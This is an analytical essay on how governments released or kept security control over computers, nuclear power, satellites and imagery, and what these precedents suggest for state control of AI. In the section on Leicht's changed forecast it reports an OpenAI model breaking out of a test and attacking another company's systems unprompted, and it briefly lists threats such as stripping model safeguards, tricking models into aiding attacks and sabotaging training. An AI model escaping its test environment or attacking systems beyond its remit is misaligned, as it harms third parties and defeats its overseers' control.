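Under the new rules, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Chinese buyers acquired 77 high-performance computers without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $8.5 million. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country.

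The Commerce Department defended its decision at a Senate hearing in September 1998 (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). It cited rapid technical change, the wide availability of such computers, the difficulty of controlling exports and the small number of military tasks that needed these machines. It called GAO's focus on foreign suppliers "an outdated Cold War concept". The department had a point, because a hostile country could buy an American computer from a dealer or acquire a used one even if no foreign company made an equivalent. In May 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration, its export control office, said the study had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997.

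GAO continued to object to the government's reasoning, noting in a February 2000 report that officials had never clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". But in December 2000 GAO itself called the system of controls ineffective. A buyer could connect many legally exported computers into a cluster, so limiting the speed of each machine did not limit their combined power.

The last increase in the table had the weakest justification. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that it followed a request from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. President Bush told Congress in a report that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign suppliers because, they said,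 industry had made its case informally. The State Department replied that clusters had made the limit ineffective anyway, but the Pentagon had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine.

### Commerce made control harder

The 2002 decision suggests that companies could obtain looser controls before the technology had spread as widely as they claimed. Yet the sales at stake seem to have been small. GAO found little demand for 190,000-MTOPS computers in the countries concerned. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that American companies sold $780 million of computers and components to China in 2004, about 3 per cent of their exports of such goods. Licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software bound for China that year totalled $35 million. These figures may not include sales that companies never attempted, and the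 industry told officials that China was an important long-term market. Even so, it is hard to argue that the immediate value of lost trade had overtaken the military value of the fastest computers.

Commercial growth had a stronger effect on the government's ability to enforce the rules. Too many personal computers were sold for officials to track, and cheap processors let buyers build larger machines. Similarly, civilians who wanted more accurate GPS positions created a market for correction services that an enemy could also use. In both cases the civilian cost of control, *B*, grew, but commercial growth also loosened control by reducing *q*. This indirect effect was hard to isolate in the history of chips because civilian demand also paid for factories abroad.

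Once its control had weakened, the government had different options for GPS and for fast computers. The Pentagon could improve one GPS signal while keeping another for itself, and it could jam the civilian signal in a war zone. The government could not separate a computer's civilian and military uses in the same way, because a machine that forecasts the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion. Officials could only restrict computers above a chosen speed and raise that threshold as ordinary machines caught up.

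The US government could keep restricting exports of the fastest computers. In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls, but a law Congress had passed in 1997 kept them in place, and in 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing it. The government could not recall computers it had already let companies export, but it could restrict the next generation, as it did with advanced chips and supercomputers in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

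## Which valuable technologies stayed under security control or were pulled back?

The internet, encryption, GPS and fast computers all ended up at least partly in civilian hands. In all four cases, control loosened as commercial value rose, so someone who studied only these might easily mistake one for the cause of the other. A fairer test also includes technologies that stayed under control after they became valuable, and technologies that the state took back.

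Leung, whose thesis covers aerospace and biotechnology as well as cryptography, argues nearly the opposite of the commercial explanation. She expects control to tighten as a strategically important technology matures, with the state consistently trying to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge and products to its adversaries.

### Nuclear power under licence

In 1946, a year after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs and reactors. According to Vermeer, the commission also owned the related "processes and technical information of any kind", and nobody could exchange information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy. The commission was formally civilian, but it made the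 country's nuclear weapons, so its authority amounted to security control.

The Act also made much nuclear information secret from the moment it was created, without an official having to classify it. Information about the design of weapons, the production of fissionable material or the use of that material to generate power was secret until the commission released it. The NSA never had such a power over encryption and had to look for laws that might apply to university researchers.

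Despite secrecy, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence and let the government share more information with industry and allies. The government owned the fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

Nuclear stations generate nearly a fifth of American electricity, and companies own most of them. But companies still need a licence to hold nuclear fuel or export a reactor, and the government keeps weapon designs and important parts of enrichment technology secret.

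A large civilian industry could grow under these rules because they restricted little that it needed. An electricity company needs heat to drive its turbines, but it does not need to know how a bomb works or to run its own enrichment plant. In the earlier model, *B* is only the civilian value that control destroys, so for nuclear power it stayed fairly small even as the industry grew.

Governments also still had a military reason to control uranium enrichment, and each new plant strengthened it. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, while bombs typically need about 90 per cent. Enriching natural uranium to 4 per cent takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, so a country that can make its own reactor fuel is well on the way to making material for a bomb.

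Several features made nuclear control workable. Fissionable material is scarce, and producing it takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Few countries could supply the equipment, and from 1974 the main exporters coordinated their sales. Almost everyone also agreed that misuse could be catastrophic. Vermeer emphasises that governments concentrated on materials, weapons tests and missiles because they could watch these, whereas secrets could not be recovered once leaked, and a determined country could rediscover them anyway.

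President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever had them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Physical control is one reason the number stayed low. The superpowers also pressed other countries not to build bombs, and some of those countries won concessions in return.

### Telling military from civilian uses

Inspectors from a United Nations agency now visit civilian nuclear plants around the world, including in countries that distrust each other. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two properties of a technology to explain why governments accept inspections for nuclear technology but not for most others.

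One factor in whether countries can control a technology by agreement is how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. If the uses are hard to distinguish, a country needs closer inspections to be sure that a rival is keeping the agreement.

The other is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. A country that allows inspections of a widely used technology takes a risk, because inspectors may also learn about its other weapons and commercial products. If a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, countries need close inspections but cannot tolerate them. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They classified 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period, and found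 that almost every attempt to limit a technology in the dead zone had failed.

Civilian and military nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 called the early stages of a plutonium bomb programme "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". But nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from other technologies, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, their concern was limited to nuclear technology.

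Spacecraft became harder to control by treaty as their uses multiplied. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could usually work out what a Soviet satellite was for. In 1967 the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, without inspections. From the 1970s, satellites served many more military and commercial purposes, and a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet officials feared that the American Space Shuttle might drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

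The theory concerns agreements between rival states, not a government's decision to release technology to its own companies. Vaynman and Volpe also leave out communications, cryptography and microprocessors, because these are not weapons in themselves. Applying their ideas to the ARPANET or encryption therefore goes beyond their evidence. Integration still seems relevant to domestic control, because a rule on a widely used technology inconveniences many more people than a rule on reactor fuel.

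### How communications satellites became munitions again

Commercial communications satellites carry television, telephone calls and data. For most of the period after 1976, the United States kept them on its munitions list with weapons, so exporters had to follow the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The government moved some of these satellites to the Commerce Department's looser rules for dual-use goods in 1992, and the rest in 1996.

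American companies also launched satellites on Chinese rockets, which led to the reversal. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers would not cover further launches until someone explained the failure, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee. Its members included engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, but no American officials, as Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*. Hughes had already investigated a similar failure in 1995.

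The companies were allowed to export their satellites but not to advise on the rockets. The restriction mattered because rockets that launch satellites have much in common with long-range missiles. A Pentagon investigation concluded that the 1996 review had probably led China to the cause of the crash, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). A House committee called the companies' conduct a serious export violation.

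How much China gained is less clear. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that many people disputed the claim that American firms had given China information critical to its missiles. By 2003 China had reported 28 successful launches in a row. The Americans' advice may have helped, but Chinese engineers might have solved the problem themselves. Loral agreed to pay a $14 million fine and spend $6 million on complying with export law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing, Hughes to Pay $32 Million for Helping China With Technology*, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million and admitted many of the 123 violations the State Department alleged.

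Several members of Congress blamed the looser satellite rules, although the violations mainly concerned rockets, which had never left the State Department's control. In its defence law for the 1999 fiscal year, Congress returned all commercial satellites and their parts to the munitions list from 15 March 1999 and removed the president's power to take them off again. This re-securitisation affected only one of the five signs of security control. Export rules again treated satellites as arms, but companies still owned and paid for them.

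According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), satellites and related items were the only dual-use goods that the law required officials to treat as arms, and no other spacefaring country treated all commercial satellites that way. The law also protected the wrong things. An American manufacturer launching from Russia had to guard the table that had held its satellite even after the satellite was on the rocket. But the law did not require officials to monitor talks between American and Russian engineers about modifying a Russian engine for an American rocket.

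### What the rules cost American companies

Critics of the 1999 law often cited the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue, which fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 41 per cent in 2002–2005. Some customers did leave American suppliers because of the rules. In 2003 Arabsat, an Arab satellite operator, ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared American export restrictions, according to The Space Review. European companies began to advertise "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no American parts covered by the arms rules. Customers could launch these satellites on Chinese rockets without American approval.

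Estimates of the lost sales vary widely.

| Estimate | Period | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| Government survey published in 2007 | 2003–2006 | $588 million a year on average |
| Government survey published in 2014 | 2009–2012 | $988 million to $2 billion in total |
| Aerospace Industries Association | 1999–2009 | $20.8 billion in total |

The industry association's estimate, reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*, works out at about $2 billion a year, more than three times the yearly average in the 2007 survey. The association was campaigning to change the rules. The surveys had a broader basis, but they too relied on companies' guesses about lost sales. In the later survey, two organisations each put their losses above $100 million, so together they account for at least a fifth of the low estimate.

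The later survey shows more clearly how the rules discouraged trade. Of the 995 respondents that exported space products under American controls, 35 per cent reported lost sales. One company said it was "the supplier of last choice" for its foreign customers. Another turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it could not work out whether they needed a licence.

Hoffner argues that the fall in American market share proves much less than critics claimed. Companies record the revenue from a satellite in the year it is launched, often three years or more after the customer ordered it. Much of the revenue for 1996–1998 therefore came from orders placed in the early 1990s, when the munitions rules still covered many satellites. Some of the satellites launched in 2002 had been ordered before the 1999 law took effect. The telecommunications industry also collapsed after 2000, and several American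 satellite companies went bankrupt. By 2013 the American share had risen to 69 per cent, higher than before the law, although satellites were still on the munitions list.

The ITAR-free satellites were less of a threat than their advertising suggested. The best-selling model turned out to contain American parts whose makers had not obtained the necessary licences, and its manufacturer had dropped the whole range by 2013. Hoffner accepts that the American share might have been higher still without the munitions rules. The evidence shows that particular companies lost business because of the rules, but not that the rules caused most of the fall in market share.

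### Why the reversal took fifteen years

Lawmakers were considering loosening the new rules by December 2000, less than two years after they took effect, but satellites stayed on the munitions list until November 2014.

The main obstacle was that only Congress could loosen the export rules for satellites, whereas presidents could raise the speed limit for computer exports whenever their advisers recommended it. A member of Congress who voted for looser rules risked looking careless about Chinese missiles, while the benefits would go to a fairly small industry. According to the 2007 survey, American space companies lost foreign sales worth about 1 per cent of their total revenue. In the later survey, 94 per cent of exporters supplied at least one American government agency, which may have reduced the pressure for change.

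By 2012 the Pentagon sided with the exporters. The Departments of Defense and State told Congress that keeping commonly available satellites on the munitions list brought "no noticeable benefit to national security". Foreign companies sold equivalents, and when buyers avoided American parts, Washington learned less about what other countries were building. The departments argued that the rules weakened an industry that American defence depended on. Hoffner adds that falling defence budgets gave the Pentagon a reason to want its suppliers to earn more from commercial customers.

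Congress returned the president's authority in January 2013 but required officials to refuse exports of these satellites and parts to China. Hoffner thinks this requirement made the reform politically possible. An executive at Bigelow Aerospace, a private space company, had predicted in 2010 that Congress would agree only if reformers took China "off the table".

The State Department's new rule, published in the Federal Register (2014), moved most communications satellites and less capable imaging satellites to the Commerce Department's list. Exports could still need a licence, but shipments to close allies often did not. Companies had asked the department to release anything with an established commercial use, and more technology in general so that the private space industry could grow. The department refused both requests and judged equipment by what it could do, not by who bought it. Helping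 foreigners investigate a launch failure, the activity that had started the dispute, remained a controlled defence service.

Reformers could point to commercial damage, but for more than a decade that was not enough. They succeeded when the security agencies expected to lose little from the change and Congress could keep the old restrictions on the country that worried it most.

### Satellite pictures the state can interrupt

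Satellite images detailed enough for spying were a government secret during the Cold War. A 1992 law set up a system for the Commerce Department to license private companies to operate imaging satellites. In 1994 the Clinton administration allowed sales of much sharper images but kept the power, known as shutter control, to order a company to stop collecting or selling images of a particular area when national security required it.

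Space Imaging, the first American company to sell satellite pictures with a resolution of about one metre, launched its satellite in 1999. When the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, the government paid the company about $2 million a month for exclusive rights to its pictures of the war zone instead of using shutter control. This achieved much the same result without a legal dispute, and the company kept its income.

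Congress also tied one restriction to foreign competition. A 1996 law barred American companies from selling pictures of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign commercial sources. For years the limit was a resolution of two metres, but the government changed it to 0.4 metres in 2020, after foreign companies had begun selling sharper images. In the earlier model's terms, the law loosened control automatically as *q*, the chance that control works, fell.

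The satellites that take the pictures are subject to separate export rules. In 2014 the State Department kept civilian imaging satellites on the munitions list if the opening that collects light was wider than 0.35 metres. A wider opening gives a sharper picture. The smallest distance at which a satellite can separate two objects on the ground is roughly

*d* = 1.22 × wavelength × height / width of opening.

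A satellite 600 kilometres up with a camera opening of 0.35 metres can resolve details about 1.15 metres across in visible light with a wavelength of 0.55 millionths of a metre. A company could therefore have a licence to sell pictures sharper than that while the satellite that took them was still treated as a munition for export.

Commercial satellite imagery falls between release and control. Companies own the satellites and sell the images, but the state decides who may operate a satellite and can interrupt sales. Because each image shows a particular place at a particular time, officials can block the few that might endanger troops without restricting the rest.

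### Comparing the cases

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and the misuse column gives the danger that worried officials most. The table omits chips because private companies owned that industry from the beginning.

| Technology | Growth of civilian value | Ease of copying | Number of suppliers | Could the state separate military use? | Severity of misuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
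| Packet networks | Enormous, mostly after release | Easy | Few, then many | Yes, with a separate network | Moderate: intrusion and disruption | Civilians took over the public network |
| Encryption | Large from the mid-1990s | Very easy | Hundreds, many of them foreign | No | Serious: lost intelligence | Research escaped control early; most export limits fell by 2000 |
| GPS | Large, even with a degraded signal | Satellites hard, corrections easy | One, plus a Russian rival | Yes, with encrypted signals and local jamming | Serious: guided weapons | Civilians got an undegraded signal; the Pentagon kept the system |
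| Fast computers | Enormous | Easy for ordinary machines, hard for the fastest | Many, but few for the fastest | Only roughly, by speed | Serious: weapon design and codebreaking | The limit kept rising, but controls on the fastest remained |
| Nuclear technology | Large after 1954 | Hard | Few, with coordinated rules | Not at fuel plants | Catastrophic | Civilian power grew under licence; control remained |
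| Communications satellites | Large | Hard, but Europeans could build them | Few, with different rules | Partly, by capability | Serious: better missiles | Release, reversal in 1999 and release in 2014, except to China and some others |
| Satellite imagery | Moderate | Hard, but foreign sellers appeared | Few, then more | Partly, by detail, place and time | Serious: targeting troops | Sales under licence, with a right to interrupt them |

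Civilian value grew in every case, so that growth alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Ease of copying fits the outcomes better. Control failed early for encryption research, which anyone could reproduce, and lasted longest for nuclear material and the fastest computers. For GPS, the outcome depended on how easily people could cancel the errors added to the civilian signal, not on how hard the satellites were to copy.

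The number of suppliers seems to matter less than whether they follow the same rules. Nuclear exporters coordinated their sales, as the United States and Japan did for supercomputers. Only a few companies could build a large communications satellite, but European companies did not have to treat their satellites as weapons, so a customer that Washington refused could buy from them.

The state's ability to separate military from civilian use seems to affect how a technology is released more than whether it is released. The Pentagon could keep a secure version of networks and GPS, while officials had to set limits on encryption and computers and keep revising them. Nuclear fuel is also hard to separate from bomb material, yet control lasted, so this difficulty does not by itself end control.

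Severity is the hardest feature to judge, because the only catastrophic case in the table also involves scarce materials, large plants and few suppliers. Biological weapons suggest that severity alone is not enough to keep a technology under security control. Most countries have agreed to ban them, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that the treaty has no system for checking compliance. The civilian biotechnology industry is very large, and its equipment is hard to tell from a weapons programme's.

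We cannot tell from seven cases which of these features matters most. Even if each of the five features had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them, so many different rules would fit the table equally well. The cases also influenced one another, because one government made most of the decisions and often learned from its earlier disputes. We would learn more from a single nuclear-like technology that was easy to copy, or an encryption-like one that was catastrophic to misuse, than from another useful product that eventually reached the market.

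## What can this history predict about the military future of AI?

Advanced AI combines features that earlier technologies had separately. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, takes huge numbers of scarce chips, much as making bomb material takes uranium and a large plant. But the finished model is a set of files, as easy to copy as an encryption program. People who forecast AI's future disagree partly because they choose different precedents. Jade Leung draws on aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. Anton Leicht at first pointed to computers and the internet, and others use the atomic bomb.

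### Leung's model of tightening control

Leung studies what she calls strategic general-purpose technologies, which could create vast economic value and affect national security. Her model has three actors. The state wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from the technology's dangers. Firms want profit. Researchers in universities and non-profit institutions want to do research and share it. Each actor's power depends on who pays for research, who innovates best, who makes the rules and how worried the public is.

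The balance between the actors changes as the technology passes through three phases. In "emergence and promise", the state pays for research that is too uncertain for private investors. In "commercialisation and proliferation", start-ups and private investors enter the field, firms take the lead in innovation, and the technology spreads abroad. The armed forces also begin to see uses for it. In "consolidation and contestation", a few large firms dominate the market and come into conflict with the state. This phase often begins with a prominent accident or misuse, which frightens the public and gives politicians a reason to legislate.

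By then the state needs the firms' technology but also wants to keep it from rivals. Leung expects both pressures to grow as the technology matures. The table compares her expectations with what she found in three American cases.

| Relationship | Expected trend | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State depends on firms' technology | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
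| State tries to stop firms spreading it | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Public objects to firms selling to the state | Stronger | Not relevant | Not relevant | Stronger |
| State supports research | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| State tries to stop researchers spreading knowledge | Stronger | Not relevant | Stronger | Stronger |
| Firms support research | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
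| Researchers clash with firms over ethics | Stronger | Not relevant | Stronger | Not relevant |

Sixteen of the 21 results match. Leung attributes most of the exceptions to differences between industries. Aerospace companies depended on government contracts, so few people were surprised or offended when they worked for the armed forces. Companies also differed in how much they had to fear from the public. Apple and Google sold to consumers and resisted government requests for access to encrypted data, while less visible service providers cooperated.

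The technology's origin mattered too. Space technology began in a military race, so security was the priority from the start. Biotechnology grew out of civilian research, and the American government treated it mainly as a source of economic growth until fears of bioterrorism rose, especially after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

These results are a weaker test of the model than they appear, because Leung refined it while studying the cases. The table also records whether a conflict grew, not who won it. Cryptography counts as a success for the prediction that the state will try harder to stop firms spreading technology, but, as Leung acknowledges, the companies eventually won much looser export rules. So did satellite makers. Her evidence therefore gives more support to the prediction that conflict over control will grow than to the prediction that the state will gain more control.

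Her choice of cases may also have favoured the state. She considered seven technologies and picked the three that scored highest for economic value, importance to security and range of uses. The seven included microprocessors but not packet networking. She rated the importance of microprocessors to security as low, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's efforts to restrict the advanced chips it paid for in the 1980s. Adding networks and chips would have given her two cases in which private companies kept a great deal of freedom.

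Leung classifies AI as civilian in origin. The 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name was an academic project, although ARPA soon paid for much of the research at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, with few conditions. She dates the commercial phase from 2013. By then, private investors had begun to replace the state as the main funders of AI, and they put more than $17 billion into it between 2009 and 2014.

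Leung made three predictions from this pattern in 2019. The first was that the state would increasingly restrict AI companies, particularly through export controls. The Commerce Department had already asked in 2018 for comments on controlling a long list of AI technologies, including neural networks, speech recognition and AI chips. She expected such controls to work poorly on software, as they had on encryption.

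She also expected AI companies to divide into those that would work with the armed forces and those that would not. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Anduril, a defence technology company, then began working on Maven. Amazon kept selling facial recognition to government customers despite staff protests.

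Her remaining prediction was that researchers would lose influence as firms took over their funding and the state limited what they could publish and where they could travel. This is the least secure of her three predictions, partly because of how she defines a researcher. Google employees, not academics, stopped the company's work on Maven. University scientists could lose influence while company engineers, whom their employers would struggle to replace, gained it.

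Leung deliberately made these forecasts conservative, extending historical trends instead of predicting exceptional events. She allowed that AI might be an exception, because firms could become richer and more powerful than any before them, researchers could organise across borders, or rivalry with China could lead the American government to direct its industry much more firmly than her model suggests.

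### Leicht's case for commercial AI

In March 2025 Leicht argued that security control of AI was possible but far from certain. His argument had four commercial premises.

1. Companies can sell language models while they improve them, so they will keep working towards more advanced AI without government orders. Nobody would have built an atomic bomb on those terms.
2. Private investors are paying for this work. If the government took it over, they might stop, because they could no longer be sure of a return.
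3. American AI companies compete hard with one another, so the state does not need to step in to speed them up.
4. The next improvements in AI are worth much more to the economy than to the armed forces. A business can use an AI agent that is fairly reliable, but a military operation needs a much safer one.

Leicht added that a takeover would be expensive and would interfere heavily in private business, and that President Trump's supporters in the technology industry opposed both. Leicht also argued that officials had little reason to disrupt the industry while the United States was ahead of China in AI. When Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks. Pentagon contracts for AI were still small, and Leicht saw no sign of a large secret programme.

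The history of chips supports the first three premises. Intel could refuse the Pentagon's money in 1979 because it had other customers. But these premises mainly explain why the state does not need to fund or own AI. They give much less reason to expect the state to leave access and exports alone. The satellite industry's commercial success did not stop Congress from tightening export rules for satellites in 1999.

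Leicht's precedents of computers, phones and the internet don't help much with prediction either. The Pentagon left the public internet before there was much money in it, and fast computers stayed under export limits the whole time their commercial market was growing.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which was also the most likely to change quickly. Leicht recognised this, writing that national security could "easily outweigh" the obstacles, especially after an external shock.

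### Why Leicht changed his forecast

By August 2026, Leicht expected security control to advance whatever its opponents did. "This will happen," he wrote in *Locked Down*. *Locked Down* does not discuss his earlier essay, so readers have to infer from the new argument why his view changed.

The clearest difference is his view of the danger. In 2025 he thought the military value of the next models would be marginal. In 2026 he described frontier models as cyberweapons and cited an OpenAI model that had broken out of a test and attacked another company's systems without instruction. He expected similar dangers in biology as developers applied their methods to the life sciences.

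Leicht had earlier treated private investment as a barrier to state control, but now it seemed to him to make control easier. AI companies depend on large data centres and nervous investors, and they need the government's goodwill. The government needs the companies for its strategic lead and to keep the stock market rising. He thinks this mutual dependence makes AI much easier to control than encryption was.

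Leicht's view of the politics also changed. The president's allies in the technology industry still objected, but they won only small concessions. Officials with little interest in technology policy made the important decisions because particular dangers alarmed them. The Treasury secretary, for instance, got involved because small banks feared cyberattacks. Leicht also thought Anthropic, which he saw as the leading AI developer, was too worried about security to lead the resistance.

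He expects government control to grow through a series of reasonable questions. If a company publishes a model, can others remove its safeguards? If it only sells access, can a customer trick the model into helping with an attack, or can a rival copy its abilities by training on its answers? Can a thief steal it from the data centre? Companies can usually answer only with probabilities, which will not satisfy an intelligence official. He expects each incident to bring a new restriction, which critics manage to soften but not remove. Eventually, companies need the government's permission to host, release or export a model, and the government often refuses.

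If Leicht's forecast is right, security control over AI will tighten even as its commercial value rises, because officials' estimate of the danger is rising faster. That would be strong evidence against the idea that commercial growth by itself loosens control.

Leicht's argument is more convincing about companies than about the technology. The government can pressure a firm that needs permits, electricity and investors, but it has much less control over a model that someone has already published. Leicht himself says that the leading open models are Chinese and that, without intervention, today's most dangerous capabilities will eventually run on consumer hardware. He suggests the state could use its own advanced AI to monitor chips and watch for rival projects. That might work inside the United States, but stopping foreign developers would require their governments to cooperate or yield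 to pressure.

In 2025 he also argued that control by security agencies is irreversible because they hold on to their budgets and secrets. The history of communications satellites suggests that it can be reversed, but slowly.

### Forecasts that start from the atomic bomb

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build human-level AI. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, but thought that AI companies might work for the state as defence contractors do, without being formally nationalised.

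The Manhattan Project is a better comparison for the stakes of advanced AI than for its industry. No atomic bomb industry existed for it to take over, so the government had to supply the money, organisation and customers. A government AI project would have to take over or redirect companies that already have all three. A war or a severe attack might persuade a government to do that, but the Manhattan Project gives little guidance on how it would go.

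In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also reason from nuclear weapons but oppose such a project. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company with a defence contract. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They think a state that alone had it could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone.

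Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would not wait for either outcome. Satellites would spot a giant American AI complex in the desert, and China could respond in stages, first spying, then having insiders or hackers secretly sabotage the training, then attacking the site's power or cooling, and finally threatening to bomb it. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They conclude that each major power can already stop the others' most dangerous projects, and call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

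They also want governments to keep powerful AI from terrorists and hostile small states. They compare AI chips to uranium and propose tracking them, perhaps by having each chip report its location. Companies would have to guard their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does, and screen for users who might want to build weapons. Companies could still pay for and run most AI development, so the plan is closer to the rules for nuclear power than to the Manhattan Project. Of the five signs of security control, it would mainly affect access, publication and exports.

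Both parts of the nuclear comparison have weaknesses. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but a government may not know how close a rival's AI project is to a dangerous result, so it could attack too early or too late. While ordinary businesses have no use for enriched uranium, they rely on AI chips for many services. That puts AI chips close to what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where agreements to limit a technology usually fail.

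### Do these forecasts help to make themselves true?

Leicht argued in 2025 that confident predictions of security control could help bring it about. The people making these predictions often had something to gain. Leading AI companies could use close ties to the government and expensive security requirements to keep out competitors. Defence suppliers would win contracts. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who would not regulate a commercial product might regulate a strategic one. Other groups then rewrote their proposals to suit the policy they expected, and each new proposal made security control seem more normal.

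This is a plausible account of how a policy debate narrows, but having a stake in a forecast does not make the forecast false. Predictions can also provoke opposition. Leicht hoped to unite free-market conservatives, opponents of an arms race and safety advocates against early security control. No essay caused the incidents he cites in *Locked Down*, which were failures of actual AI systems. The self-fulfilling argument may explain why officials turned to military and intelligence agencies after those failures, but not why the failures happened.

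Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to state control of AI. He argues that the surveillance and concentrated power needed to control AI worldwide could be more dangerous than AI itself, and that some governments would cheat. The Soviet Union did so after joining the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. His argument is mainly about what governments should do, and it will affect what they do only if enough voters, companies or legislators agree, as happened in 1987 when Congress took civilian computer security away from the NSA.

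### RAND's four precedents

Writing for RAND in 2024, Vermeer compares four technologies and suggests that each could be a guide to a different kind of AI.

| Technology | How people governed it | Kind of AI it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Treaties, inspections and control of materials | Very dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor |
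| The internet | Public money at first, then open standards and private leadership | Low risk |
| Genetic engineering | Voluntary pauses, then rules written largely by scientists | Potentially very dangerous but widely accessible |
| Encryption | Export controls and secrecy, without lasting agreement | None in particular; Vermeer advises caution |

AI researchers might agree to restrict their own work, as genetic engineers did in the 1970s, a possibility that the other forecasts mostly leave out. Early in that decade, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms and feared that they might create microbes that cause cancer. They voluntarily stopped some experiments, and universities and companies all observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists, officials and a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which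 the work could resume.

Voluntary restraint later proved less reliable. By 2013 scientists had a much more precise tool for editing genes, and many called for a halt to using it to make heritable changes in people. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited. Other researchers had known about his work but not stopped him. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

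The Asilomar approach depended on a fairly small group of scientists who could agree and make their colleagues comply. If Leung is right that AI researchers will lose influence to firms and the state, AI will be harder to govern this way. Competition between companies also makes a voluntary pause difficult, because the first company to pause would lose ground to its rivals.

Vermeer thinks agreement matters for state control too. In his account, restrictions on encryption worked for a while after 1979 because the NSA had persuaded academics that its concerns were legitimate. The restrictions became harder to defend once companies and researchers felt shut out of the decisions. Secret rules for AI could lose support in the same way, even if the danger is real.

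His scheme works only if governments can separate low-risk AI from high-risk AI, as he acknowledges. That may be difficult, because the same model can help a student with homework and help someone else find weaknesses in a power company's software.

### Where the precedents stop fitting

In most of the earlier cases, the armed forces initially paid for or controlled the technology, and the question was why they released it. Modern AI was developed by private companies that fund, own and sell it, so by the five signs it started out largely free of security control. The state therefore has little to release, but it can buy the technology (spin-on) or impose new restrictions.

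Spin-on does not require security control. When the Pentagon made it easier to buy commercial chips in 1994, chipmakers stayed free to sell to everyone else. Growing military use of AI is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that the state is taking control. The closest precedents for state control of AI are officials' attempts to restrict technology developed by outsiders, such as public-key encryption in the 1970s and commercial satellites in 1999. The NSA failed to stop cryptographers from publishing, but Congress succeeded in restricting satellites. Satellite makers were a few identifiable companies that already needed export licences, whereas academics could simply publish. Frontier AI companies resemble the satellite makers in this respect.

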